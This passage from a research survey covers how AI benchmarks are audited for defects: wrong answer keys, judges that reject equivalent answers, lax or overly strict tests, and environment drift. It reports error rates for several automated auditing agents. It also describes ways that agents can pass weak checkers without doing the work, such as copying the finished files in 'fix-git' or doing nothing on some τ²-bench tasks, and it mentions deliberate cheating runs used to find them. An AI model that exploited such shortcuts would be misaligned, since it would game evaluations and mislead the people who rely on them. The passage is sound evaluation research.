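The statistics also can't be calculated for a question that every model fails, because a result that never varies can't be correlated with anything. All 12 models that Yue and Vance tested failed the 69 disputed MMLU questions, so the statistics can't be calculated for those questions from these models alone. Unanimous disagreement and response patterns therefore reveal different errors, and an auditor with enough data should use both.

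The method needs results from many models. Human exams have thousands of test takers, while the nine benchmarks had results from 40 to 91 models, many of them trained in similar ways. Precision rose with the number and variety of models, and Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. A new benchmark rarely has that many results, so its builders can't easily use the method before release.

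### Omni-MATH-2: when the judge is wrong

A model can also appear to disagree with the key when it gives the same answer in another form. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, studied this in Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. A language model called Omni-Judge marks answers by comparing them with the key.

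A mathematician first read the whole set twice, and the team edited 647 problems and tagged 247 as unsuitable for this kind of marking. Some of the tagged problems depended on a missing picture, and others required a proof or an estimate. One was to find the perimeter of a figure that the text didn't include. GPT-5 asked for the figure, and Omni-Judge marked this response as incorrect.

Five models then answered the remaining 4,181 problems, and both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini graded their answers. The ranking depended on the judge, and Gemini 3 Pro came first only when GPT-5 mini graded. The judges differed most on the hardest problems, where Omni-Judge's scores ranged from 12 points below GPT-5 mini's to about four points above, depending on the model being tested.

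Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges disagreed about an answer by GPT-5. They set aside 14 that came from errors in the problems or keys. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it failed to recognise equivalent answers. In one problem, the key is the sum, for *i* from 1 to *n*, of the smaller of *n* + 1 − *i* and 2*i* − 1. GPT-5 answered *n*(*n* + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. For *n* = 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and GPT-5's formula gives 20/3, which rounds up to 7. The two are equal for every *n*, but Omni-Judge rejected the answer because only one expression involved rounding.

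However, a better judge can't make up for a wrong key. In another problem, the task is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1) and their reversals, but (9, 2) also works, because 9² + 2² = 85 is divisible by 9 × 2 − 1 = 17. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers every solution. GPT-5 mini followed its instruction to treat the key as correct and marked the answer wrong, while Omni-Judge marked it correct.

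Eleven of the 14 set-aside cases had a wrong or incomplete key like this one, and the other three had an ambiguous problem statement. The mathematician who read the set twice had missed those ambiguities, and Ballon and colleagues noticed them only when they tried to solve the problems.

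## Audit agents run across many benchmarks

Researchers can compare an answer key with models' answers only after several models have taken the test. An AI agent can look for defects before then by reading a task's files, and researchers can run the same agent on many benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0, released in November 2025, is a demanding test of such an agent because its builders had already checked the tasks unusually carefully.

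### Terminal-Bench 2.0 after three hours of review per task

The benchmark has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as recovering lost work from a code repository or speeding up a database query. Before release, people spent an average of three hours reviewing each task. The builders also used language models to look for faults and had an agent try to cheat on every task, which can expose tests that can be passed without doing the work.

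An outside researcher then audited the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released after the builders did their checks. The model received each task's description, files, reference solution and tests, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered the task. It gave 15 tasks a 3 or lower. The researcher reviewed these by hand, found real problems in ten and none in two, and lacked the expertise to judge the other three. Precision was between 67% and 87%, depending on how many of those three had real problems. The researcher was a fellow at a company that makes audit tools and so had some interest in the result.

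The lowest rating went to a task called *fix-git*, in which the agent must find and merge website changes that are no longer attached to any branch of the repository. The finished files were in a folder the agent could read, and the tests checked only the final contents of the files, so an agent could pass by copying the finished files across without merging anything.

In another task, *regex-log*, the reference solution broke the task's rules by accepting internet addresses with a leading zero, such as 192.168.01.1. The tests included no such address, so a cross-run would have found no disagreement. In one of the false flags, Opus 4.5 objected that a task required only 90% accuracy, although the task description states this threshold.

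These ratings covered only the strength of the tests, but users were finding other faults. Within months, the benchmark's public trackers held more than 50 open reports of defects. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, which changes 28 of the 89 tasks. The AI developer Z.ai had already flagged 11 of these in its own corrected version, 5 came from other public reports, and 14 came from a new audit by agents. Two tasks are counted under more than one source. The paper doesn't mention the Opus 4.5 audit, so it is unclear whether that audit influenced the repairs.

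In the new audit, one agent gathered a task's files, records of earlier attempts and public complaints. A second agent identified the defect and drafted a repair. A third ran the reference solution in a freshly built environment and challenged the second agent's conclusion. The agents could only propose changes, and a human maintainer decided whether to accept them.

The 28 tasks had three main kinds of fault, and some had more than one:

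- **The description and the tests disagreed** in 57% of the tasks. In *query-optimize*, the tests failed any solution that changed a single byte of the database file, which the description didn't forbid. The repaired description does.
- **Something outside the task had changed** in 43%, such as a software package or a website that the task relied on.
- **The environment was too limited** in 29%. Some tasks had so little memory, disk space or time that even a correct solution could fail.

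Because of the second fault, drift, a cross-run before release isn't enough. A reference solution can pass in January and fail in June even though nobody has edited the task. Reading the files is a poor way to detect drift. When Buchanan and colleagues compared several cheaper models as auditors, the models agreed poorly on which tasks had drifted, with a kappa of only 0.21 to 0.41. Rerunning the reference solution reveals any drift that breaks it.

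The repairs raised some scores by up to 12 percentage points. Across 19 agents, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.958, and no agent moved more than three places. Most of the change came from five tasks that agents had passed at most 15% of the time and now passed more than half the time. The two weakest agents scored lower than before. They seldom solved hard tasks, which made up 19 of the 28, and some repairs removed credit for wrong solutions.

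Time limits still affected the results after the repairs. More than half of failed attempts on the new version ended when time ran out. With the default limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in a simpler agent program called Terminus-2. Most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues raised the limits to 32 times the default. A correct solution could fit within the default limits, so they weren't exactly defects, but they made slower agents look less capable.

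### How three general auditors examine a task

The Terminal-Bench audit grew out of maintaining one benchmark. Three other systems from 2026 are meant for many benchmarks, and they differ in how much of the work they leave to a model.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, give the model the most freedom. Their system, Auto Benchmark Audit, works in three steps:

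1. A collector agent downloads the benchmark's code, data and paper. It writes and runs a program that lists every task in one standard format, with the location of the description, reference solution, tests and environment. It also leaves notes on where the grading code is.
2. An auditor agent opens a fresh session for each task. It reads the files with ordinary command-line tools and compares what the description asks for with what the tests require.
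3. The auditor reports each problem with a category (description, environment or grading), a severity, the files that support the claim and a suggested repair.

To judge how severe a fault is, the auditor imagines giving five experienced developers only the task description and considers whether most of them would write a solution that passes. If they would, the task is sound, however hard it is. If they could reach the expected solution only after some investigation, the fault is minor. If no amount of expertise would help, it is major. For example, a description might say "sort the records" while the test accepts only descending order by a second column that the description never mentions.

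The auditor can work in static mode, where it sees only the task, or in trajectory mode, where it also reads records of agents' attempts and their test results.

BenchGuard, which first appeared in April 2026, gives the model less to decide. It puts a task's description, reference program, grading script and environment settings into a single prompt (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*). The model works out what the task requires, then checks the reference program, the grading script, the description and the environment, in that order. Finally, it merges findings that a single repair would fix. The model also states its confidence in each finding, and BenchGuard drops those below 0.3. BenchGuard also uses ordinary programs to run some simple checks.

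Comparing a task's files can reveal faults that don't show in any single file. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis problems, the description specifies a file of heart recordings called `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference program reads `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. The task had passed several rounds of human review.

COBA (component-based benchmark auditing) relies more on fixed rules. *AgentSuite* (Suh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that many errors are mismatches between connected parts of a task: the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring. COBA tests these connections with both rules and model review.

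Rules and models can catch different errors in a task. Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight on 3 May, and the expected actions include a call to a tool named `book_flight`. A rule can confirm that the tool exists and that the date in the call is 3 May, but it takes a model or a person to notice that the expected flight is the cheapest only if the user has no luggage.

### Serious faults flagged in a quarter of the tasks

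Wang and colleagues ran Auto Benchmark Audit on 168 benchmarks, using Claude Opus 4.7 in static mode. Some were benchmarks that at least two of five leading AI developers had cited when releasing a model. The rest came from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference. The auditor examined 34,285 tasks and flagged major issues in 25.7% of them and only minor issues in another 15.1%.

| Field | Benchmarks | Tasks audited | Major issue flagged | Only minor issues flagged |
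|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medicine | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Images and other media | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Information retrieval | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
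| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| **All** | **168** | **34,285** | **25.7%** | **15.1%** |

Wang and colleagues attribute the high rates in some fields to complicated grading, which leaves more room for unstated assumptions. Mathematics has the lowest rate, and most of its problem statements ask for a single number. But a wrong number is hard to detect by reading. Epoch AI eventually found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, and an auditor could have found most of those errors only by solving the problem.

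A few of the highest rates have a different cause. The auditor flagged 197 of the 200 entries it examined in BenchmarkCards, 115 of 116 in PrefCleanBench and 26 of 27 in BenchRisk. BenchmarkCards is a collection of documentation about other benchmarks, PrefCleanBench compares ways of cleaning training data, and BenchRisk rates the reliability of benchmarks. None of them is an ordinary set of questions for a model, so their entries understandably made poor test questions. Without these three, the rate for safety falls from 42% to 37% and the overall rate to 25%.

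The auditor usually sampled 200 or 500 tasks from a large benchmark and took every task from a small one, so a benchmark with more than a million questions counted no more toward the overall figure than one with a few hundred. The figure is therefore not an estimate for all benchmark tasks.

Earlier audits of some of the benchmarks produced roughly similar totals, though they may have flagged different tasks. In SWE-Bench Pro, the auditor flagged 227 of the 731 tasks, or 31%, including those with minor issues. OpenAI's investigator agents had flagged 27%, and its engineers 34%. For Humanity's Last Exam, the auditor found major issues in 27% of a sample of 500 questions, while HLE-Verified, which used expert reviewers, changed the question text or the answer key for 25% of the whole exam.

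The comparison on SWE-bench Verified is less favourable. Auto Benchmark Audit flagged 21 of the benchmark's 500 tasks for major issues and 36 for minor ones. OpenAI's engineers had reviewed only 138 tasks and found serious faults in 82. If the engineers were right, the static audit caught at most 57 of those 82 (70%), or at most 21 (26%) counting only its major flags.

### How many of the flags were right

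To measure precision, Wang and colleagues checked a sample of the flagged issues by hand. The sample included 56 major and 30 minor issues from static audits of 12 widely used benchmarks, and 25 major issues from the trajectory audit of SWE-bench Verified.

| Sample | Issues | Fully confirmed | At least partly confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, static | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor, static | 30 | 63% | 83% |
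| Major, trajectory (SWE-bench Verified) | 25 | 92% | 96% |

If 73% of the major flags were right on every benchmark, roughly 19% of the tasks would have a confirmed major issue, rather than the 25.7% that were flagged. The 73% comes from a sample of 56 issues, so its 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 83%. The rate is even less certain for other benchmarks, because the sample came only from those that AI developers commonly report. Nobody has measured how often the flags are right on the less-used conference benchmarks, including those such as BenchmarkCards where the auditor flagged nearly everything.

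Seeing other agents' attempts at a task seems to help an auditor. Wang and colleagues audited eight benchmarks both with these attempts (trajectory mode) and from the files alone (static mode). Trajectory mode flagged major issues in 8.5% more of the tasks. Static mode had flagged major issues in only about half of the tasks that trajectory mode did. Wang and colleagues take this overlap as support for the cheaper static audits, but static mode missed the issues in the other half or rated them as less serious.

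BenchGuard still leaves people many findings to sort. Tu and colleagues ran it with five models on 50 tasks from BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had independently revised 17 of these tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues. The models produced a total of 383 findings, including duplicates, of which 111 at least partly matched one of the experts' issues and 272 did not.

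An unmatched finding may still be correct, since the experts could have missed something. In one task, the reference program silently leaves out two samples, which the description never mentions. All five models flagged this, but the experts did not. Tu and colleagues reviewed all 272 unmatched findings in under an hour and judged 24 of them to be strong signs of a real inconsistency. These 24 came from only five groups of related problems. Most of the others were warnings about scoring, data conventions or minor points of wording. About 35% of the findings therefore led to something clearly useful.

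Suh and colleagues report that COBA closely matches expert reviewers on widely used agent benchmarks and finds problems that people struggle to catch by hand.

Buchanan and colleagues have the best evidence on both kinds of error. They ran their Terminal-Bench agents on 34 randomly chosen tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 other benchmarks. The collection's builders then reviewed all 34 by hand, including the 20 the agents had not flagged. They confirmed 12 of the 14 flags, a precision of 86%.

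The reviewers also found defects that the agents had missed: a wrong reference answer, a checker whose grade could change between runs, and an exam question with two plausible answers. If these were in three unflagged tasks, recall was at most 12 out of 15, or 80%. Two further bugs in shared grading code affected 13 tasks, some of which the agents had already flagged for other reasons. An agent can easily overlook shared code when it examines one task at a time.

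On Terminal-Bench itself, the same workflow flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that the maintainers finally repaired, which gives a precision of 57% and a recall of 71%. These figures are weak evidence of how well it finds unknown defects, because the maintainers chose which tasks to repair partly based on its flags.

These audits are cheap compared with expert time. Auto Benchmark Audit cost about $0.60 per task, so the run over 168 benchmarks probably cost around $20,000. BenchGuard, which makes one model call per task, cost about 12 cents per task with Claude Opus 4.6 and one cent with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Auditing the 50 BixBench tasks with all five models cost under $15 in total.

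### Scores without the flagged tasks

Wang and colleagues also recalculated models' scores on five benchmarks after removing the tasks that the trajectory audit had flagged. Average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the percentages appear to be percentage points. When they removed tasks with either major or minor issues, average scores rose by 12.8 points on DABstep, a data-analysis benchmark, and by 10.5 points across all five benchmarks. Some models also changed places in the rankings.

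A rise of this size doesn't show that the removed tasks were unfair, because removing tasks that are merely hard can raise a score just as much. Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 tasks, including 6 of the 20 that an auditor flags. Without those 20, it passes 64 of 80, and its score rises from 70% to 80%.

This is a particular concern in trajectory mode, because an auditor that reads a failed attempt may be biased towards blaming the task. Wang and colleagues tested whether agents' failures caused the additional flags and concluded that they did not. The high precision on SWE-bench Verified supports their conclusion. Still, repairing a task provides better evidence than removing it. The five Terminal-Bench tasks with the largest gains improved after repairs that focused on their checkers, and Buchanan and colleagues found that the old checkers had often rejected valid solutions.

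### Right verdict, wrong reason

An auditor can flag a defective task without identifying what is wrong with it. For example, an auditor might review the ScienceAgentBench task that names the wrong heart recording and report only that the description doesn't specify how many decimal places to use. The flag would look correct because the task is defective. But a maintainer who followed the advice would add a sentence about decimal places, and agents would still analyse the wrong file.

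*Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* (2026) measures how often this happens. It introduces Task Verification Bench, a test for auditors built from published corrections to coding benchmarks. Each question is an original task with a defect that the benchmark's own authors have acknowledged and repaired, so the answer is known. The auditor receives only the original files and has to find the defect.

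The study scores each auditor in two ways. *Verdict-level recall* is the share of defective tasks that the auditor flags for any reason. *Root-cause recall* is the share for which it also identifies the defect the authors acknowledged. If an auditor flags nine of ten defective tasks but identifies the acknowledged defect in only four, its verdict-level recall is 90% and its root-cause recall is 40%.

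In the study, the two measures differed by up to 54 percentage points. GPT-5.4 in Codex had a root-cause recall of 35% to 60% on SWE-bench tasks and two sets of Terminal-Bench tasks. The 96% recall of Longtail-SWE's judges isn't comparable because it is a verdict-level figure.

Root-cause recall can underrate an auditor that finds a second, genuine defect the authors never noticed, because that finding would count as a miss. It is still the more useful measure for someone who has to repair the task.

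When Tu et al. and Wang et al. measured how many known defects their systems found, they also required the auditor to identify the same cause. The table gives their results for exact matches.

| Auditor | Model | Known defects | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto Benchmark Audit | Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 14 (67%) |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 in BixBench | 15 (63%) |
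| BenchGuard | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 in BixBench | 13 (54%) |
| BenchGuard | Five models combined | 24 in BixBench | 20 (83%) |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 in ScienceAgentBench | 10 (83%) |
| BenchGuard | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 in ScienceAgentBench | 10 (83%) |

The BixBench results are probably the most reliable, because the experts made their revisions without BenchGuard. Single models found 54% to 63% of the 24 issues, close to the top of the range on Task Verification Bench. Combining the findings of five models raised this to 83% but produced many more findings to read. Only 11 of the issues were found by at least three of the five models.

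The other two sets are easier than they look. BenchGuard's own audits found the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects, which the benchmark's creators then confirmed, so the list cannot include a defect that every model missed.

For Terminal-Bench, Wang and colleagues took their list of known defects from the maintainers' proposed repairs. They left out changes to resource limits, outdated dependencies and faulty reference solutions, which are hard to notice by reading. The repairs were independent of their own findings, as they say, but the maintainers also had help from agents. Buchanan and colleagues tested their workflow with Claude Opus 4.6, the same model that Auto Benchmark Audit used here. Similar models tend to find the same defects, so a list made entirely by people might have given a lower figure than 67%.

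Giving an auditor more information or tools doesn't always help. On Task Verification Bench, GPT-5.4 was worse at finding the cause when it could also use the test software, because it tended to attribute failed solutions to its own code. Gemini was less prone to this. In BenchGuard's tests, Opus 4.6 found 11 of the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects when the prompt included agents' programs, and 10 when it didn't. BenchGuard also found that adding summaries of agents' attempts on BixBench helped some models and made others worse.

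### Testing a suspected defect by running it

Most of these results come from models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released by April 2026, and newer models may well be better auditors. The more recent *Veritas* (2026), published in November, presents a system for generating checkers and uses it to audit the official checkers of six benchmarks. It also changes the method by turning each suspected defect, where possible, into a concrete solution and running that solution against the real checker.

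An auditor can check a claim that a test is too weak by writing a short script, instead of relying on a reviewer's opinion. In the *fix-git* task, the script would copy the finished files without merging anything. If it passes, the defect is real. The maintainers can rerun the same script as a negative control after the repair.

The audit confirmed defects in 27 of 82 tasks from ALE, a benchmark where leading agents score below 1% on the hardest tasks. In τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, 57 of 146 tasks had checks that were too weak. In 33 of those, the checker rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted one that got the task slightly wrong. In the other 24, an agent could pass the database comparison by doing nothing. Auto Benchmark Audit had flagged no major issues and five minor ones in the 114 τ²-bench tasks it read, although the two audits may have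 covered different parts of the benchmark.

Across the six benchmarks, more checkers were too lenient than too strict. The earlier Terminal-Bench repairs had mostly dealt with tasks where correct solutions failed. *Veritas* examined 66 tasks in the later Terminal-Bench 4.0 and found that 6 still accepted a deliberately corrupted output.

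## The error categories compared

The search method helps explain why *Veritas* found mostly lenient checkers. If a deliberately wrong solution passes, that proves the checker is too lax. But as *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* points out, a failed solution doesn't by itself prove that a checker is too strict, because the solution may be wrong.

Auditors also give the same faults different names. Their schemes range from three categories for Terminal-Bench to 19 for Humanity's Last Exam. The table groups the main categories into nine errors.

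| Error | Effect on grades | Checks likely to find it | Possible repair | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source misread or wrongly formalised | Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances | Comparison with the source | Correct the formulation and rebuild whatever depends on it | Some *FrontierOR* formulations had wrong indices. |
| Description omits a requirement | Wrong rejections | Solver attempts, blind re-solving | State the requirement | The *vuls* description didn't mention removing ".app". |
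| Description is ambiguous | Wrong rejections | Several solver attempts, blind re-solving | Reword it, or accept every reasonable reading | A DeepSWE task doesn't specify whether to report a counter before or after resetting it. |
| Description contradicts the checker | Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances | Solver attempts, blind re-solving | Correct whichever part is wrong | The Open Library description asks for one leading space, but the test requires two. |
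| Description gives away the solution | Neither, but a pass means less | Comparison with the reference solution | Remove the hint and keep the required result | The *tutanota* description named the code to change. |
| Checker too strict | Wrong rejections | Solver attempts | Loosen the test or discard the task | The *pylint* tests need a function name that no solver was told. |
| Checker too lax or empty | Wrong acceptances | Negative controls | Add tests | A cache that stores nothing passes the *flipt* tests. |
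| Reference solution or answer key wrong | Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances | Solver attempts, comparison with the source, cross-run if the checker is independent | Correct it and grade again | An HLE key placed a nerve injury in the wrong part of the brainstem. |
| Environment or grading machinery faulty | Mostly wrong rejections | Repeated cross-runs, negative controls | Fix the software or raise the resource limits | Some Go tests ran out of memory. |

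### Matching the check to the error

A cross-run never uses the description, so it can't find any of the four description errors. To find them, somebody has to write a solution from the description or compare the description with the other parts of the task. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), which describes a system for building coding benchmarks, reports that engineers reviewed 58 verdicts by the system's automatic grader and judged five wrong. In all five, the grader had failed a solution to a task whose description omitted something the grader required, such as the permitted values of a field.

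Leaked solutions and lax tests help a solver pass, so solver attempts seldom expose them, but unusual patterns of results can hint at them. Zhu and colleagues advise builders to look for agents that consistently fail easy tasks, since those tasks may be impossible, and for agents that succeed only on difficult tasks, since those may contain a shortcut.

A contradiction between description and checker can cause errors in both directions, because a solution that ignores the description may pass.

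Errors from misreading a source are the hardest to catch by running code, because several parts of the task often share the mistake, as with the missing capacity rule in the delivery example. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found such errors in benchmarks that require a model to apply written rules. The same mistake affected both the reference answers and the replay meant to check them.

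A solver can sometimes expose a bad formalisation without seeing the source. *Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can write software along with computer-checked proofs that it meets its formal specifications. An agent can also submit a proof that the task is defective, in one of three forms:

- the reference implementation breaks at least one specification;
- no possible implementation satisfies a particular specification;
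- each specification in a group is achievable, but no implementation can satisfy all of them.

For example, a specification might require a sorting function to return its list in ascending order and also to put the largest element first, which no function can do for every list. *Vero* reports that such errors can survive a successful build and a curator's review, and come to light only when an agent tries to prove that the software is correct. These proofs can't reveal a specification that is consistent and achievable but not what the builders intended, so finding that error still requires someone who knows the intention.

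### One mismatch with two names

The same fault can appear in two rows of the table. The *pylint* task tests for a function name that its description doesn't mention. OpenAI classified this as a test that is too narrow, but under the scheme for SWE-Bench Pro V2 it would count as an unstated requirement. The first label suggests loosening the test, while the second suggests adding the name to the description.

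BenchGuard, which sorts defects into 14 subcategories, requires the auditor to attribute a problem to the description if it could belong to either the description or the reference solution. Tu and colleagues describe a biology task that requires comparing patients with a disease to a control group. The reference program also adjusts for sex, which the description doesn't specify. BenchGuard records this as an incomplete description, though the adjustment could also reasonably be considered an error in the program.

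Incomplete descriptions were also the most common finding for all five models that Tu and colleagues tested. They argue that this reflects a real tendency, because builders forget which of their choices a stranger wouldn't know. That is plausible, but the rule must have added to the count.

### When a solver can infer a requirement

No description states everything, so an auditor has to decide how much a solver should infer. Suppose a task asks for a list of users without duplicates, and the test accepts only alphabetical order. Seven in ten competent developers would sort the list anyway. The auditors would treat this task differently:

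- Auto Benchmark Audit considers whether most of five imagined developers would pass, so it would probably call the task sound.
- *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* requires every reasonable correct solution to pass, so it would call the task defective.
- Dan and colleagues had engineers state any new behaviour that a hidden test checks, so they would add the order to the description.
- OpenAI counts a missing requirement only if a solver couldn't reasonably infer it, so the verdict would depend on the reviewer.

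Under the strictest of these standards, a test can count as defective even if it does almost no harm. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* tried its two judge models on 94 tasks that earlier reviewers had cleared and that at least 90% of leading systems had solved. The judges flagged four, each because the description leaves a choice open, such as the order of a list or the wording of an error message. Nearly every system happens to make the choice that the test expects. The study counts the four as false flags, although the open choices arguably fit its own definition of a defect.

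Specialist fields add another difficulty, because a reader may not know what is standard. *FrontierOR* leaves out common-sense rules, and Zhai and colleagues accept an exam question's unstated assumption if it is standard in the field. Only someone trained in the field can apply either policy reliably.

*TestJack* (2026), an audit method for coding benchmarks, uses a count of models rather than an opinion to decide whether a requirement is ambiguous. A requirement is ambiguous if the description doesn't state it and most models that pass the official tests don't implement it. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in the benchmark DeepSWE have an underspecified description, even though its creators wrote the descriptions from scratch and reviewed them.

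One of these tasks adds alerts to a monitoring tool called Updo. The reference solution counts consecutive recoveries, but once the service has recovered it resets the counter before preparing its report, so the report gives the count as zero. A developer could just as sensibly report the count before resetting it. All the solutions that *TestJack* examined passed the official tests, so this ambiguity had not yet caused any of them to be rejected. If someone made the tests stricter by copying the reference solution's behaviour, they would wrongly reject solutions that report the count first.

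The count is easy to reproduce, but it is valid only if models are representative of reasonable readers. If most models overlook something that a careful engineer would notice, the rule wrongly classifies their mistake as a fault in the description.

### When a strict test enforces an incidental detail

A test has to demand something definite, and the definite thing may be only one of several good choices. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* rates this on a scale from 1 to 4:

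1. The tests check what the description states.
2. They add only what a careful reader would infer.
3. They check visible behaviour but insist on one valid choice among several.
4. They check how the solution works internally, for instance by calling a private function.

Tasks rated 3 or 4 count as defective. In one task from Django, a form field for dates crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The description only requires fixing the crash, but the test passes only if the field returns exactly "0-0-0". For other invalid dates, the field already returns whatever the user typed. A developer who follows that pattern fixes the crash but fails the test.

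To check its flags, the study regraded 2,186 solutions from leading systems that had failed only the tests for the requested change. After a model loosened the flagged tests, 61% of these solutions passed. In the control group, where the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions passed. The difference suggests that many of the flagged tests had rejected good work.

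The control group also shows how easily a legitimate requirement can look incidental. Most of its passes came from five tasks. In four of them, the solutions the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one that the original test covered. For example, if a user reports that a function crashes on an empty list, a good developer will probably also check an empty dictionary, so a test for the dictionary is fair even though it goes beyond the report.

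Even one model can place the same task on different sides of this line. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two judges and also loosened the tests. It left 15 of the 108 flagged tasks it was given unchanged because it now judged their tests consistent with the description. The two judges also agreed less on ordinary tasks than on clear cases. Their kappa was 0.62 across all of SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 0.82 on the tasks the study used to measure accuracy.

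Experts sometimes revise a question because they assume the grading is stricter than it is. One BixBench question asks for the difference between two medians, and reviewers added an instruction to give it as a decimal rather than a percentage. Tu and colleagues consider this unnecessary because the grading model accepts both forms.

### When an omission is intended difficulty

Some information is left out deliberately because the solver is meant to find it. *FrontierOR* omits the mathematical formulation and any hints about a suitable algorithm, since it measures whether a model can work these out. In coding benchmarks, the description usually has to specify what the program should do, but the solver decides how to do it.

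This line is less clear in data analysis, where the method affects the result. Another BixBench question asks for the correlation between the length of genes and their average activity. The reference program first removes every gene with a total count below 10, a step missing from the description. An experienced biologist might well remove genes with almost no activity, because their measurements are mostly noise. A benchmark could reasonably expect this, but nobody can deduce that the cutoff is 10 rather than 5 or 20.

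In such cases, it helps to ask whether a solver could find the missing information by working harder. A solver can look up a naming convention in the existing code or a rule in an airline's manual, but not the limit of 10. Leaving out that limit is therefore fair only if the checker also accepts answers based on other sensible limits.

### Why the published shares can't be ranked

Several audits report how often tests require unstated details or check too little. The table converts their figures to shares of the tasks in the second column.

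| Audit | Tasks | Defects counted per task | Tests demand unstated details | Tests too lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 that o3 often failed | One | 54% | Not reported |
| OpenAI's engineers, July 2026 | All 731, but reviewed only 286 flagged ones | Several | Not reported | 9% (as the main problem) |
| Dan and colleagues | The same 731 | One | 19% | At most 5% |
| *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* | The same 731 | Only this defect | 35% | Not examined |
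| Buchanan and colleagues | All 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Several | 18% (any mismatch with the description) | Not reported separately |
| *Longtail-SWE* | 364 before repair | Several | 82% | 89% |

The rates in the table depend partly on which tasks each audit started from, so they don't show that the tasks in the last row are the worst or that those from Terminal-Bench are the best. When the judges in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* examined all of SWE-bench Verified, they flagged 23% of the tasks. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 systems had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of those systems had solved. An audit that starts from failures, as OpenAI's did in February, will therefore flag a much larger share of tasks than an audit of the whole benchmark, even if both use the same standards.

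OpenAI and Terminal-Bench also differ in how many labels they give each task. OpenAI's February categories add up to 59.4%, the total share of faulty tasks, so each faulty task appears in only one category. The three Terminal-Bench categories add up to 129% of the 28 repaired tasks, because some tasks have more than one fault.

Giving each task a single error label can undercount some errors. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) examined 1,507 tasks about security flaws in software. In 178 of them, the main problem was a coverage mismatch in which the official fix left part of the flaw in place. Another 39 tasks also had an incomplete fix but a different main label, so counting only the main labels would give 178 incomplete fixes instead of 217.

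Three estimates of how many tasks have unstated details differ widely, though all cover the same 731 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* flagged 258 tasks, and Dan and colleagues counted 141. The team behind SWE-Bench Pro Verified started from public complaints and revised 75 tasks because the tests were too narrow. Since the tasks were the same, the differences must come from how each group searched and the standards it applied.

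The labels don't match exactly either. Dan and colleagues' category for insufficient tests covers both tests that miss part of the change and tests that check incidental details instead of behaviour. Some of its 34 tasks may therefore have tests that are too strict, so the table gives "at most 5%" for lax tests.

The largest gap is between Dan and colleagues' results and those for the 364 unrepaired tasks from *Longtail-SWE*. Luna flagged 300 of these tasks (82.4%) for undocumented details and 323 (88.7%) for insufficient coverage. Only 328 tasks were flagged in all, so at least 295 (300 + 323 − 328) were flagged for both.

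If the judge had been allowed only one label per task, either fault could have looked rare, depending on which label it chose when both were present. If it had always chosen undocumented details, 82% of tasks would have had that label and at most 8% would have been labelled as having weak tests. If it had always chosen weak tests, the figures would have been 89% for weak tests and at most 1.4% for undocumented details.

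Dan and colleagues classified each repaired task by the change to its description if there was one, otherwise by the change to its tests, and otherwise by the change to its grading files. A task with both a gap in its description and weak tests would therefore appear only under description gaps.

The two sets of findings also differ in how they were checked. Nobody confirmed Luna's findings on the 364 tasks, and in a separate check, the panel of three judges that included Luna rejected half of the sound tasks. Engineers reviewed every flag from V2's two audits. They usually lost a task if they called its test weak, so they may have been more forgiving of small gaps.

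Human writers had already added lists of requirements to SWE-Bench Pro, while only models had screened the descriptions of the 364 tasks, so some of the difference in unstated details is probably real. Measuring how much would require applying the same audit, with the same set of labels, to a random sample from each collection.

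## Rules for repair and what audits leave undetected

After confirming a defect, a benchmark's builders decide whether to repair or discard the task and, if they repair it, whether to change the tests too. They also decide whether a person or a model gives the final verdict, and when to stop. The table shows these choices for five benchmarks.

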